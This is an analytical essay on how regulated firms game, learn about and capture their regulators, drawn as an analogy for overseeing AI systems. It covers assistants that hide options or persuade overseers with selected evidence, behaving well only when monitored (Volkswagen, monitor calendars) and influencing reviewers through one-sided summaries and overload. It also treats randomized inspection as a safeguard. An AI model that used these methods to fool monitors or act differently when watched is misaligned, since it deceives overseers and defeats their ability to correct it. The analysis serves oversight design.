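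The researchers also simulated a person choosing between five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. An assistant with no information of its own did best by hiding none, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as many products as it could, which in effect made the choice for her. Even an assistant with the right goals can therefore take decisions away from a person who makes many errors.

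An assistant can also take a decision away from a person by acting without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, considers an assistant that can act at once or wait for a person who may stop it. In one example, the assistant writes code to delete files on a user's computer. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, and only the user knows which version she has. If the assistant always waits for her decision, they average 1 point. They average 1.75 if it waits only when the code is for the newer version, which could crash her computer, and runs code for the older version immediately, since a mistake there does little harm.

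Garber and colleagues prove that giving a person more information can make an AI assistant defer to her less. How often a system defers to its overseer is therefore not a measure of how well its goals match hers.

These models assume that the assistant has exactly the same goals as the person. A real overseer cannot assume this, and a system trained to win her approval might produce the same short summary as one trying to keep her from making a mistake. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing systems that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

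### Whether overseers can learn to discount

A system that chooses flattering evidence can influence an overseer even when she discounts that evidence correctly. In the persuasion example, the overseer knows that the tests are lax, so a pass raises her confidence from 30% to only 50%. The system still gets its 60 approvals because 50% is enough for her to approve. Learning from experience to discount the evidence would not change this, because she already does so perfectly.

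Discounting works better when the overseer gives scores. Lang and colleagues show that the distortion in training would vanish if the overseer knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about what it might have done, though they call this unrealistic. The overseer in the persuasion example is similarly well informed, but the outcome differs because she can only approve or reject. Suppose she instead scored each proposal by her confidence that it was safe. The 60 that pass would score 50% and the other 40 would score 0%, for an average of 30%. Any other set of tests would give the same average, so the system would gain nothing by choosing between them.

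She could also commit in advance to a stricter rule, rejecting every proposal she is not certain is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can make this commitment forces the sender to reveal the whole truth. In the example, she would then approve all 30 safe proposals and no unsafe ones. The rule is hard to keep, because if she considers approving an unsafe proposal and rejecting a safe one equally bad, she would do better to approve a proposal that is 80% likely to be safe. And if no available test can make her certain, she will reject everything.

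Economic models suggest that an overseer who learns from experience can still be persuaded. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024), the sender makes no commitment, and the receiver does not know the sender's reporting rule but learns from past results how to respond to each kind of report. If she learns well enough that eventually no other fixed set of responses would have gained her much more, the sender can still get almost as much as in the original model. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion. An overseer who learns therefore ends up in roughly the same position as the judge who convicts 60% of defendants.

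Lin and Chen also show that the sender cannot do much better than that if the receiver has no private information and her learning meets a stricter standard. Under this standard, she could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of her responses with another in the situations where she used it. Some simpler learners, who mostly choose whatever has worked best on average so far, do not meet this standard, and in at least one case a sender can exploit them for significantly more.

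Averages also don't show when the mistakes happen. Suppose the overseer approves every proposal that the system marks as safe, provided that at least half of those it has marked so far turned out to be safe. The system marks the first 200 proposals honestly, 60 of them as safe. It then marks everything as safe. By the time its record has fallen to 50%, she has approved another 150 proposals, 105 of them unsafe. She has now approved 210 of the 350 proposals, the same 60% as before, but every unsafe approval came after a long period in which the system's record was perfect.

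She also has to find out which proposals were unsafe. If she finds out 50 proposals later, she approves 50 more before she stops. If she never finds out, she can't learn from them. And if a single unsafe approval can do irreversible damage, she learns from it too late to prevent that damage.

Real overseers may also become less careful over time, as Anthropic's paid testers did during a session. A long run of harmless requests seems to have led them to approve even a plainly dangerous command.

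## How regulated firms learn about their regulators

A regulated firm can find out when an inspector will look, how a test works, which officials are checking on it and what an agency has on file, often just by reading what the regulator publishes. A firm that plans around a public inspection calendar is adapting to existing rules, which differs from gathering intelligence by seeking out information nobody else has asked for. The evidence of adaptation is much better, and most of it concerns air pollution in the United States.

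The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on the main pollutants in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each area meets them. If an area fails, the state must write a plan to clean up its air, factories there face stricter rules, and the EPA can delay highway projects. Local agencies oversee the factories but also answer to the EPA, and both the agencies and the factories benefit from low readings.

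### Monitors that follow a public calendar

Many monitors for fine particles draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA has let some sites run only one day in three or one day in six. Until 2024 it published each year's sampling dates on its website, so anyone could look up the days when a nearby monitor would be off.

Monitors record nothing while they are off, so *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite that passes overhead at about 10:30 every morning. The satellite estimates the amount of particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013 near 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule. Pollution averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level through the five days when the monitors were off and dropped sharply on the day they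 ran.

Few other causes of pollution follow a six-day cycle, so chance or the weather is an unlikely explanation. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to follow the monitoring schedule. Pollution did not follow the six-day cycle around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly ran on the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap had been about 2.1% while they operated, and it disappeared afterwards.

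After the closures, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had probably been cutting back when the monitor was on, without polluting more later to make up for it.

The response was larger when the risk of a penalty was higher. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it.

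This pattern makes it unlikely that factories were acting alone, because they usually lack ready access to last month's readings, while local governments have it. When they forecast bad air, those governments also issue alerts asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that alerts were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The monitoring calendar seems to have influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts he studied, too few to explain the whole gap. He suspects that some governments also coordinate with local industry but could not observe this directly.

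Some industries can adjust their output more easily than others. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, who run their plants at about 60% of capacity and can choose when to increase production. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and changing their output in response to monitoring would be expensive.

All of this is adaptation. The EPA had published the calendar, and local agencies had collected last month's readings themselves.

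### A second look by the EPA's inspector general

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered the later period from 2014 to 2020. It used daily pollution estimates that combine satellite data, weather data and monitor readings. When monitors were off, estimated pollution was about 9% higher around sites that ran every third day and about 4% higher around sites meant to run every day. The result for sites that ran every sixth day was inconclusive.

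These figures are hard to reconcile with Zou's, since he found a clear gap at six-day sites but one too small to be significant at three-day sites. Zou's study is stronger. The inspector general's national comparison used only one explanatory variable, whether the site was running, and did not adjust for season or weather. It also included days affected by unusual events such as wildfires. The report acknowledges that these choices may have made its estimates less accurate.

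A separate site-by-site check is more informative. Of 423 sites on intermittent schedules, 151 (36%) had significantly worse air on average when they were off, and only 17 when they were on. Chance would not produce so large a difference, particularly as the office had set a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. Among 609 daily sites, 22 had worse air when off and 24 when on.

The EPA Office of Inspector General did not accuse anyone of hiding pollution at any particular site, and its method could not have shown who was responsible. Industry representatives had told the EPA that it would not be worthwhile for a plant to track the monitors and change its production to match. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. The EPA had already stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, after the office raised concerns, and now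 gives it only to agencies and others who need it.

### Reading the wind

*Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) tests whether power plants respond to wind direction, which is less regular than a calendar and so harder to plan around. A monitor detects more of a plant's pollution when the wind blows towards it from the plant. The study compares daily emissions from US coal-fired plants between 2011 and 2022 with the wind direction at each plant and the position of the nearest monitor in a national network.

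The plants emitted 0.8% more sulphur dioxide and 0.4% more nitrogen oxides when the wind was one standard deviation more favourable to them. In percentage terms, this is about half of Zou's effect. The plants burned no more fuel on those days, which suggests they ran their pollution controls less.

Several comparisons make coincidence less likely. Gas-fired plants, which are much cleaner, showed no such response. The coal plants' rate of carbon dioxide emissions, which plants usually have no equipment to control, did not change with the wind. The response was stronger when the plant and the monitor were in the same state. When the nearest monitor was across a state line, Sun found no significant effect, presumably because its readings could not prompt the plant's own regulators to act against it.

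A plant would need only a map and a weather report to respond this way, and both are public. The government already had the evidence, because plants must send it hourly readings from their smokestacks, and Sun took the emissions data from those readings. But an area's legal status depends on monitors in the surrounding air, so the plants had a reason to keep the readings from those monitors low.

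### Monitors that stop on bad days

Local agencies also decide when their own monitors are out of service. The EPA typically accepts a monitor's data if it takes at least 75% of its required samples in each quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that they were no dirtier than the rest.

In September 2013, lane closures near the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams in New Jersey. Investigators later found that the closures were political revenge. A particle monitor in nearby Jersey City had stopped three days before the lanes closed and stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment fault.

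In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether the same monitor tended to stop when local authorities expected bad air, but did not try to settle what happened that week. Between 2007 and 2014 Jersey City issued 21 pollution alerts, and on those days the monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country, all meant to run continuously. With that many tests, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so they gave each monitor invented alerts on random dates and checked how often these were followed by a drop as large as the one after the real alerts. They also applied a standard correction for false positives and inspected the patterns by eye.

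The remaining monitors were clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. The test had not used location, so noise alone would not be expected to produce clusters. Monitors in counties already breaking a pollution limit were also 64% more likely to be on the list.

Readings from nearby monitors could fill in some of the missing days. On 23% of those days, particle levels at the listed monitors would have exceeded the level set as the annual limit. The journal version of the study, published in May 2026, also reports such clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

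When Mu and colleagues showed their results to EPA staff, the staff suggested that an agency expecting a pollution episode might innocently take a monitor offline for maintenance so that it would be ready in time. The researchers reply that, if so, the maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared to measure. The statistics are not evidence of motive, but in either case the data the EPA received made the air look cleaner than it was.

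An agency that did this on purpose would need its own forecast and knowledge of the 75% rule, and it would help to know how little of the data the EPA checks. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no misuse of the codes that agencies give to explain each missing reading. But in a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff chose only about 20 data points for detailed review. The office estimates that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years that such an audit covers.

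### When the inspectors arrive

Some inspections have no published date, so the people being inspected can react only once they know the inspectors are there. In 2016 and 2017, China's central government sent inspection teams to one group of cities after another, for about a month each. Researchers could therefore compare cities under inspection with cities not yet inspected.

Sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal power plants were 25 to 52% lower during the inspections, then reverted by 54 to 62% on average once the teams left. To adjust their emissions this way, the plants only needed to know whether the inspectors were still in town. An earlier analysis put the fall in concentrations at 25 to 27% and found that pollution was back to its old level within two or three months. Pollution returned fastest at state-owned plants that answered to the central government, which had sent the inspectors.

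The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has made unannounced visits to them since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients fared differently during those visits. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, the study used data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared each visit with the three weeks before and after it.

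Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap in these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be very small. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions, which counts against the idea that hospitals took fewer patients that week.

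The researchers think deaths may have fallen just because hospital staff were more careful when somebody was watching. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the fall was not directly related to the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital, so the hospitals, which had not predicted anything, do not seem to have been trying to impress the inspectors either.

That is good for the patients, but it makes it harder to know how a hospital normally performs. A surprise visit prevents preparation, but the inspectors may still see a better week than usual. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* describes a Danish trial in which unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems.

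### Recognising the test, or the tester

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. With this software, the company did not need to know in advance when a test would take place. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

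The company admitted what the software was for, so no statistics were needed here to rule out chance. The company also did not need inside information to recognise the test, because regulators publish their test procedures so that every manufacturer faces the same test.

Zou sees the same pattern in both cases, where pollution drops below its normal level only while somebody is measuring it. Cost probably explains much of the enormous difference in scale. A county has to persuade drivers and factories to pollute less for a day, and each such day costs something. Once Volkswagen had written the software, every car could switch its behaviour automatically at almost no further expense.

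Uber went further and singled out individual people. Its Greyball program, which became public in March 2017, denied rides to certain users, including officials who were trying to catch the company's drivers breaking local rules. Uber acknowledged the program and said it would stop using it against local regulators. This was intelligence-gathering in the full sense, because Uber had to work out which of its customers were officials. But even Greyball did not require the company to predict how an official would judge what he saw.

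### Asking for the regulator's own data

Public-records laws let a firm request an agency's records. Investors and rivals can file the same requests for their own purposes, so the number of requests from businesses would be a poor measure of how closely firms study their regulators. A plant in Port Arthur, Texas, is a clearer case, because the firm that requested the data was the one the regulator was measuring.

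The plant, a major source of sulphur dioxide, belongs to Oxbow Calcining, which heats a residue of oil refining to make a material used in aluminium production. In 2016 Texas's environmental agency placed an air monitor about half a mile away. Oxbow, which helped pay for such monitors, arranged to receive its readings every five minutes. At the time the public website gave only hourly averages. The state would have given the detailed readings to anyone with a suitable server, but according to Grist's *Any Way the Wind Blows* (2023), no other company in Texas had asked.

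Oxbow combined the readings with wind data and set up software that emailed its staff when the wind blew towards the monitor and the readings passed a threshold. The alerts did not help much at first. Early on 10 January 2017, the readings climbed to almost double the federal limit. The plant manager tried one adjustment in the afternoon and shut down a kiln at six in the evening, but by then the plant had already exceeded the limit for the day.

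Over the next 18 months, the company ran what it called "75 experiments", changing how the plant operated and seeing how the plume dispersed. It said in court that it was looking for a way to comply with the rules. The reporters Sadasivam and Aldern analysed data for the following year from a lawsuit spreadsheet, which recorded the wind, the monitor's readings and the state of each kiln every five minutes. At least one of a particular group of kilns was off about 40% of the time when the wind blew north, towards the monitor, but the plant did not make these changes when the wind blew in other directions.

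Oxbow called the analysis "flawed". A former business partner had accused it in court of gaming the monitor, and Public Health Watch's *A prodigious Port Arthur polluter will voluntarily install pollution controls* (2026) reports that the company dismissed this as "a conspiracy theory" and won the case. But the case arose from a contract between two companies, and Oxbow had acknowledged the earlier experiments. The remaining dispute is mostly about their purpose and legality. In Oklahoma, where another Oxbow plant had the same kind of access, the state withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings down, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

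Of the cases here, Oxbow's most closely resembled the position of an AI system in training. It could try something, receive a score from the monitor within about half an hour and try something else. It could therefore learn what worked without a theory of how the regulator thought.

### How little a firm needs to know

The useful knowledge in these cases was whether Zou's monitors were on that day, which way the wind was blowing at the coal plants, and whether the Volkswagen was on a test stand. None of this required predicting a particular person's judgement. An AI system that behaved well only under observation would likewise need to distinguish tasks that somebody will judge from tasks that nobody will, and it could do this even if it were quite bad at predicting what any one reviewer thinks. Poor prediction of individuals is a better protection against the tailored persuasion described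 earlier, because there a system has to know how much evidence its overseer requires.

The counties and coal plants that responded to the monitoring calendar had something to lose and could easily change their behaviour. Counties far below the limit had the same calendar but did not respond, and neither did coal plants whose nearest monitor was in another state. The distortion was therefore largest around counties close to failing, where the EPA most needs accurate readings.

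A small rise in pollution on unmonitored days can change whether a county near the limit passes. Suppose that a county's true average is 15.8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, the limit is 15, and the monitor runs every sixth day. If pollution is 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, the monitor records an average of about 15.6 and the county correctly fails. If it is 7% higher, the monitor records about 14.9 and the county passes. In its own data, the EPA Office of Inspector General identified 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off. Accounting for the gap would have changed 31 of them from a pass to a fail under the current limit.

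Researchers and reporters could find these responses only because a second record existed that the people under scrutiny did not control or did not expect anyone to examine. Zou used satellite data, Sun used smokestack readings, and the reporters in Texas had documents from a lawsuit. The monitors' own data would have looked normal. Most checks have no second record to compare against, so it is hard to estimate how common such behaviour is among regulated firms. The frequency of active intelligence-gathering is even harder to estimate, because Oxbow and Uber are single cases that came to light through a lawsuit and a leak.

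## How regulated firms shape their regulators

A firm that knows what its regulator looks for can change its own conduct and can also try to change the regulator's decisions. It may give business to the people who monitor it, hire officials into better-paid jobs, or supply much of what officials read. These efforts do not always help the firm.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry will often seek rules that keep rivals out rather than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. The agency that regulated American airlines, for instance, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

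Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail journey was longer. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

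People now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the term. Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry may gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves the public well.

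Under one definition, capture is a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that its actions explain an appreciable part of the change. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for the public interest in the laws the agency is supposed to carry out.

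Much well-known evidence of capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. The letter only predicts capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof. Carpenter and Moss consider airline regulation the strongest American case, but even there they say proof of the industry's intent and action is hard to find. They accept that such a strict standard may miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are currently the bigger problem.

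Capture can also be weak, meaning that the industry's influence makes regulation less useful but still better for the public than no regulation. When capture is strong, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established firms from competition, but in recent decades the cases that have caused most alarm are those in which firms got agencies to weaken rules or not enforce them.

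### Doing business with the monitor

Chinese city leaders' promotions depend partly on pollution readings from their cities' monitoring stations. Until 2016, the cities ran those stations themselves, and some officials had water sprayed near the sensors to lower the readings. The central government then handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the running costs and spread each firm's stations over several provinces, hoping to prevent close ties with local officials.

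This left a gap, which *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies. The six firms also sell monitoring equipment and services, and a city could still buy these from the firm that monitored it. Fisman, Wang and Ye collected 431 contracts from 2015 to 2018 and compared each city's purchases from its own monitor with its purchases from the other five firms, before and after the reform. Neither earlier dealings between a city and a firm nor the distance between them predicted which firm monitored the city.

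After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitor in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms. The average chance in 2015 was 12.5%. Both figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point, so they overstate how common such contracts were overall. The increase came from cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was young enough to be eligible for promotion in 2018. The researchers found no effect where the secretary was 58 or older and so unlikely to be promoted.

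After a city signed a contract with its monitor, the pollution its stations reported fell by 3.3 to 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the air around the same stations did not change significantly. The stations' readings dropped soon after the signing and had not been falling before it.

The lower readings seem to have affected which factories the cities punished. Before these contracts, a polluting factory had about a 3% chance of an air-pollution penalty each quarter. Afterwards, the chance for factories within 15 kilometres of a station fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of that difference came from more penalties for the distant factories, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. Penalties for other kinds of pollution did not show this pattern.

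Air quality may have suffered too. Among the more polluted cities, those that bought from their monitor ended 2018 with about 0.56 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than if they had improved as much as the others. For comparison, an earlier study estimated the whole benefit of China's real-time monitoring programme at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. Fisman and colleagues call the 0.56 figure a rough calculation, and cities that signed such contracts also differed from the rest; they were larger, for example.

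A city's familiarity with the firm that monitors it could explain the contracts, but not why the stations' readings fell when the satellites' did not. Familiarity would also tend to grow slowly, whereas the purchases jumped as soon as the reform began. The researchers did not observe any bargain, and there may not have been an explicit one, since a firm that hopes for another contract can guess what readings the city would like.

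This study comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most do, because the cities could not influence the satellite measurements of their air, and the contracts are a definite action. The intent behind the contracts is still an inference from who stood to gain. The case is also not capture in Stigler's sense, because a private company was monitoring a city government.

### The next employer

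Officials often leave an agency to work for the firms they regulated, a pattern known as the revolving door. Researchers have found evidence that the prospect of such a job can make officials lenient, to please a future employer, or strict, to show their skill.

The US patent office is a good place to look for leniency because each examiner decides many similar cases, and within a specialist group the office assigns applications more or less at random. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to recruit former examiners and can pay them much more than the office does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

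Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would otherwise have granted 60 of a firm's 100 applications would have granted about 68 to 71. The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21 to 27% less often, so better applications are unlikely to explain the higher grant rate.

To check whether firms had hired examiners who already liked the firms' work, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that an examiner might have hoped to join but never did. Examiners who later left for a firm also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as that employer. They favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were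 hiring many examiners.

None of this requires an explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe needs an agreement, which an investigator can uncover, whereas the revolving door can work when both sides just observe past behaviour and follow industry norms.

The best-known evidence for strictness comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher at the agency. Damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile for such work than when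 it was at the 50th. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely.

This fits the idea that law firms were hiring for expertise, which a lawyer can best demonstrate by winning hard cases. But deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC brought, and a lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have kept a case out of court. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, considered the study creative but thought its limitations were too great to support meaningful conclusions.

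Evidence from bank regulation points in the same direction but is weaker. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 career histories from a networking website and found that more regulators left for private jobs at times and in states with more severe enforcement. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect fewer to leave then. However, the study tracked job moves and did not measure how strict individual officials had been. Lucca and colleagues also mention a less flattering explanation, that officials may favour complicated rules because knowing those rules makes them more valuable to a bank.

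The patent and SEC results can both be true. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while the SEC study mostly compared lawyers with each other, regardless of the defendant. An official could be tougher than her colleagues overall and still go easy on the one firm she hopes to join. Patent examiners also make many small decisions that hardly anyone reviews, with the firm's name on the file, while SEC lawyers fight a few public cases, where weakness would be easier to notice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise reports that research conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency.

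### True information from an interested party

Even a regulator who wants no favours or job from the firms has to learn about the industry from someone, and the firms usually know the most about it. They can influence an honest official without telling her anything false.

Suppose a regulator considers a product equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and her rules require four studies. A study finds no harm 80% of the time if the product is safe and 40% of the time if it is unsafe. The firm submits four competently done studies, and none finds any harm. If those are the only studies it ran, she should be about 94% confident that the product is safe. But if the firm ran ten and submitted the four most favorable, she should be only about 62% confident, because ten studies of an unsafe product would still produce at least four such results about 62% of the time.

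The four reports are identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully would not help her. If she assumes that the firm ran only four, a firm that reports selectively will mislead her, but if she assumes that every firm runs ten, she will be too hard on a firm that reported everything. Being honest does not help her choose the right assumption. The overseer was better off in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, because she knew exactly how the system chose its tests.

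She might look for confirmation from someone with nothing to gain, such as a charity. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared donations from the charitable foundations of large American companies with the public comments that federal agencies receive on proposed rules. Shortly after receiving a donation, a charity was more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor, and its comments resembled the donor's more than other charities' did. When charities that had recently received a donation commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was also closer to what the donor had written. The charities may have sincerely agreed with their donors, but an official who did not know about the donations would have counted two independent opinions when there was arguably only one.

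A firm can also influence a regulator by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the comments can be any length. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that a stream of technical letters, meetings, memoranda and appeals can wear down an agency's staff and drive out the groups that would have challenged the industry's account but lack the resources to read it all. Wagner calls the result information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Her article concentrates on pollution rules, and she considers the danger greatest where the issues are technical and hard to explain to the public.

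Agencies sometimes give their overseers too little information. They are supposed to list planned rules in a twice-yearly agenda, which members of Congress use to keep track of rulemaking. Nou and Stiglitz found in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016) that about 70% of rules proposed from 1983 to 2014 had not first appeared in the agenda. The omissions seemed strategic towards Congress but not towards the president. Agencies may have left out some rules for innocent reasons, such as a change of priorities.

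Information from self-interested firms can also help a regulator. In *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace*, Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle used data on fines at more than 8,000 industrial sites over 12 years to study firms that report their competitors' violations to the EPA. The more a company's competitors spent on lobbying the EPA, the more likely the agency was to fine the company's sites that handled large amounts of toxic chemicals, and the less likely it was to fine its other sites. A company's own lobbying had no significant effect on its fines, which is not what we would expect if firms were simply buying leniency.

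Barber and colleagues conclude that competitors' tips help the EPA concentrate on the most harmful violations. They observed the lobbying but not the tips, although a senior EPA official confirmed to them that firms report each other. If they are right, an informant with selfish motives can leave the regulator better informed. The informant still chooses whom to report, so a polluter with no well-connected competitors may attract less attention than it deserves.

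Over time, officials may also start to see problems as the industry sees them. Scholars call this cognitive or cultural capture, which Engstrom (2013) describes as a "creeping colonization of ideas". It is particularly hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if the industry set out to change how officials think and the public was worse off as a result.

### Which of these an AI system could use

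None of these studies involved an AI system, so applying their findings to one is an inference, and only parts of it are supported by direct evidence.

An AI system cannot hire anyone, so it cannot influence its supervisors through the prospect of a job. A tester who hopes to work for a model's developer might go easy on the model or test it especially thoroughly, but that influence would come from the developer. Automated graders have no careers, so this kind of influence does not apply to them.

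An overseer's dependence on an AI system is easier to imagine. A Chinese city had to spend money to give its monitor a reason to please it, but an AI system might not have to do anything, because developers give it work for their own reasons. It might write the tests its successors have to pass, or maintain the software that the monitors run on. An overseer who restricted such a system would lose a tool she needed, so she has a reason to overlook its faults.

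Many Claude Code users already rely on one AI model to check another, and in Anthropic's test the checking model did better than people. But whether overseers go easier on a system because they need it is still speculation. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised AI-built monitors as a future concern, not a problem they had observed.

Information is the channel of influence with the most evidence. A coding agent often writes the plan, the change, the tests and the summary that its reviewer reads, which is a larger share of the reviewer's information than most firms could give a regulator. Lang and colleagues showed that when people see only part of the work, training can favour work that looks better than it is. Anthropic's suppression experiments suggest that what an overseer reads already depends partly on what the model has learned about graders, although the effects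 were mostly superficial.

Overload could be a bigger problem with AI systems than with firms, because a firm has to pay lawyers and engineers for each additional page, while an AI system can produce a thousand pages for very little. Anthropic's paid testers became less careful as requests piled up, but this isn't evidence that any system sends extra requests to tire reviewers. Wagner's argument suggests that the harm doesn't depend on such a plan.

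Carpenter and Moss's requirement that capture be intentional does not suit AI systems well. It makes sense for firms because it separates those that corrupted a regulator from those that were lucky. But training can produce one-sided summaries without any intent on the system's part. Developers could measure the summaries' influence without settling whether it was intended. They could give two groups of reviewers the same proposed changes, one with the agent's summaries and the other with an independent engineer's. If the group reading the agent's summaries approved more of the unsound changes, those summaries would be distorting reviewers' decisions.

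## Safeguards that make the overseer hard to predict

A firm that knows when an inspector will come, how a test works or who will judge the result can plan around them. Regulators have therefore tried keeping each of these secret, and AI developers can do much the same. These safeguards stop working once the firm or AI system learns the secret, which it might do through repeated experience, a leaked document, or signs that a situation is artificial.

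### The arithmetic of random inspection

Suppose a factory gains 10 from each day on which it breaks a pollution rule. An inspector visits one day in six and fines the factory 66 if she finds a violation. If she picks her days at random, the expected fine for a violation is 11 (66 ÷ 6), which is more than the factory gains, so it complies every day. If she makes the same number of visits but publishes a calendar of them, the factory complies on those days and breaks the rule on all the others. The EPA's public calendar for air monitors had a similar weakness.

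Random timing deters violations only if the fine is large enough, in this example more than 60. With a fine of 50, the expected fine is about 8 a day, which is less than the factory gains by breaking the rule, so it breaks the rule every day and pays when caught. If the inspector announced her dates, the factory would at least comply on those days, one in six. An overseer with weak penalties may therefore do better to announce her checks and use them where violations would do the most harm.

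How she randomizes her visits also matters. Suppose she promises one visit in each six-day week and rolls a die to choose the day. Once she has come, the factory knows it is safe until the next week, so it breaks the rule on the remaining days, an average of 2.5 out of six. She can prevent this by rolling the die every morning and visiting whenever it shows a six, even if she visited the day before. The factory then can't use her past visits to predict the next one.

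Leaks do more damage than one might expect because they also weaken deterrence on days without a warning. Suppose a clerk warns the factory before half of the visits. On a day without a warning, the chance of a visit falls to 1 in 11 and the expected fine falls to 6, so the factory breaks the rule on all of those days.

| How the inspector chooses her days | Days of violation in every 60 |
|---|---|
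| Published calendar | 50 |
| One random day in each six-day week | 25 |
| A new random draw every day | 0 |
| A new random draw every day, but half the visits leak | 55 |

With a fine of 66, deterrence fails once more than about 11% of visits leak. Raising the fine to 200 would increase that threshold to about 74%.

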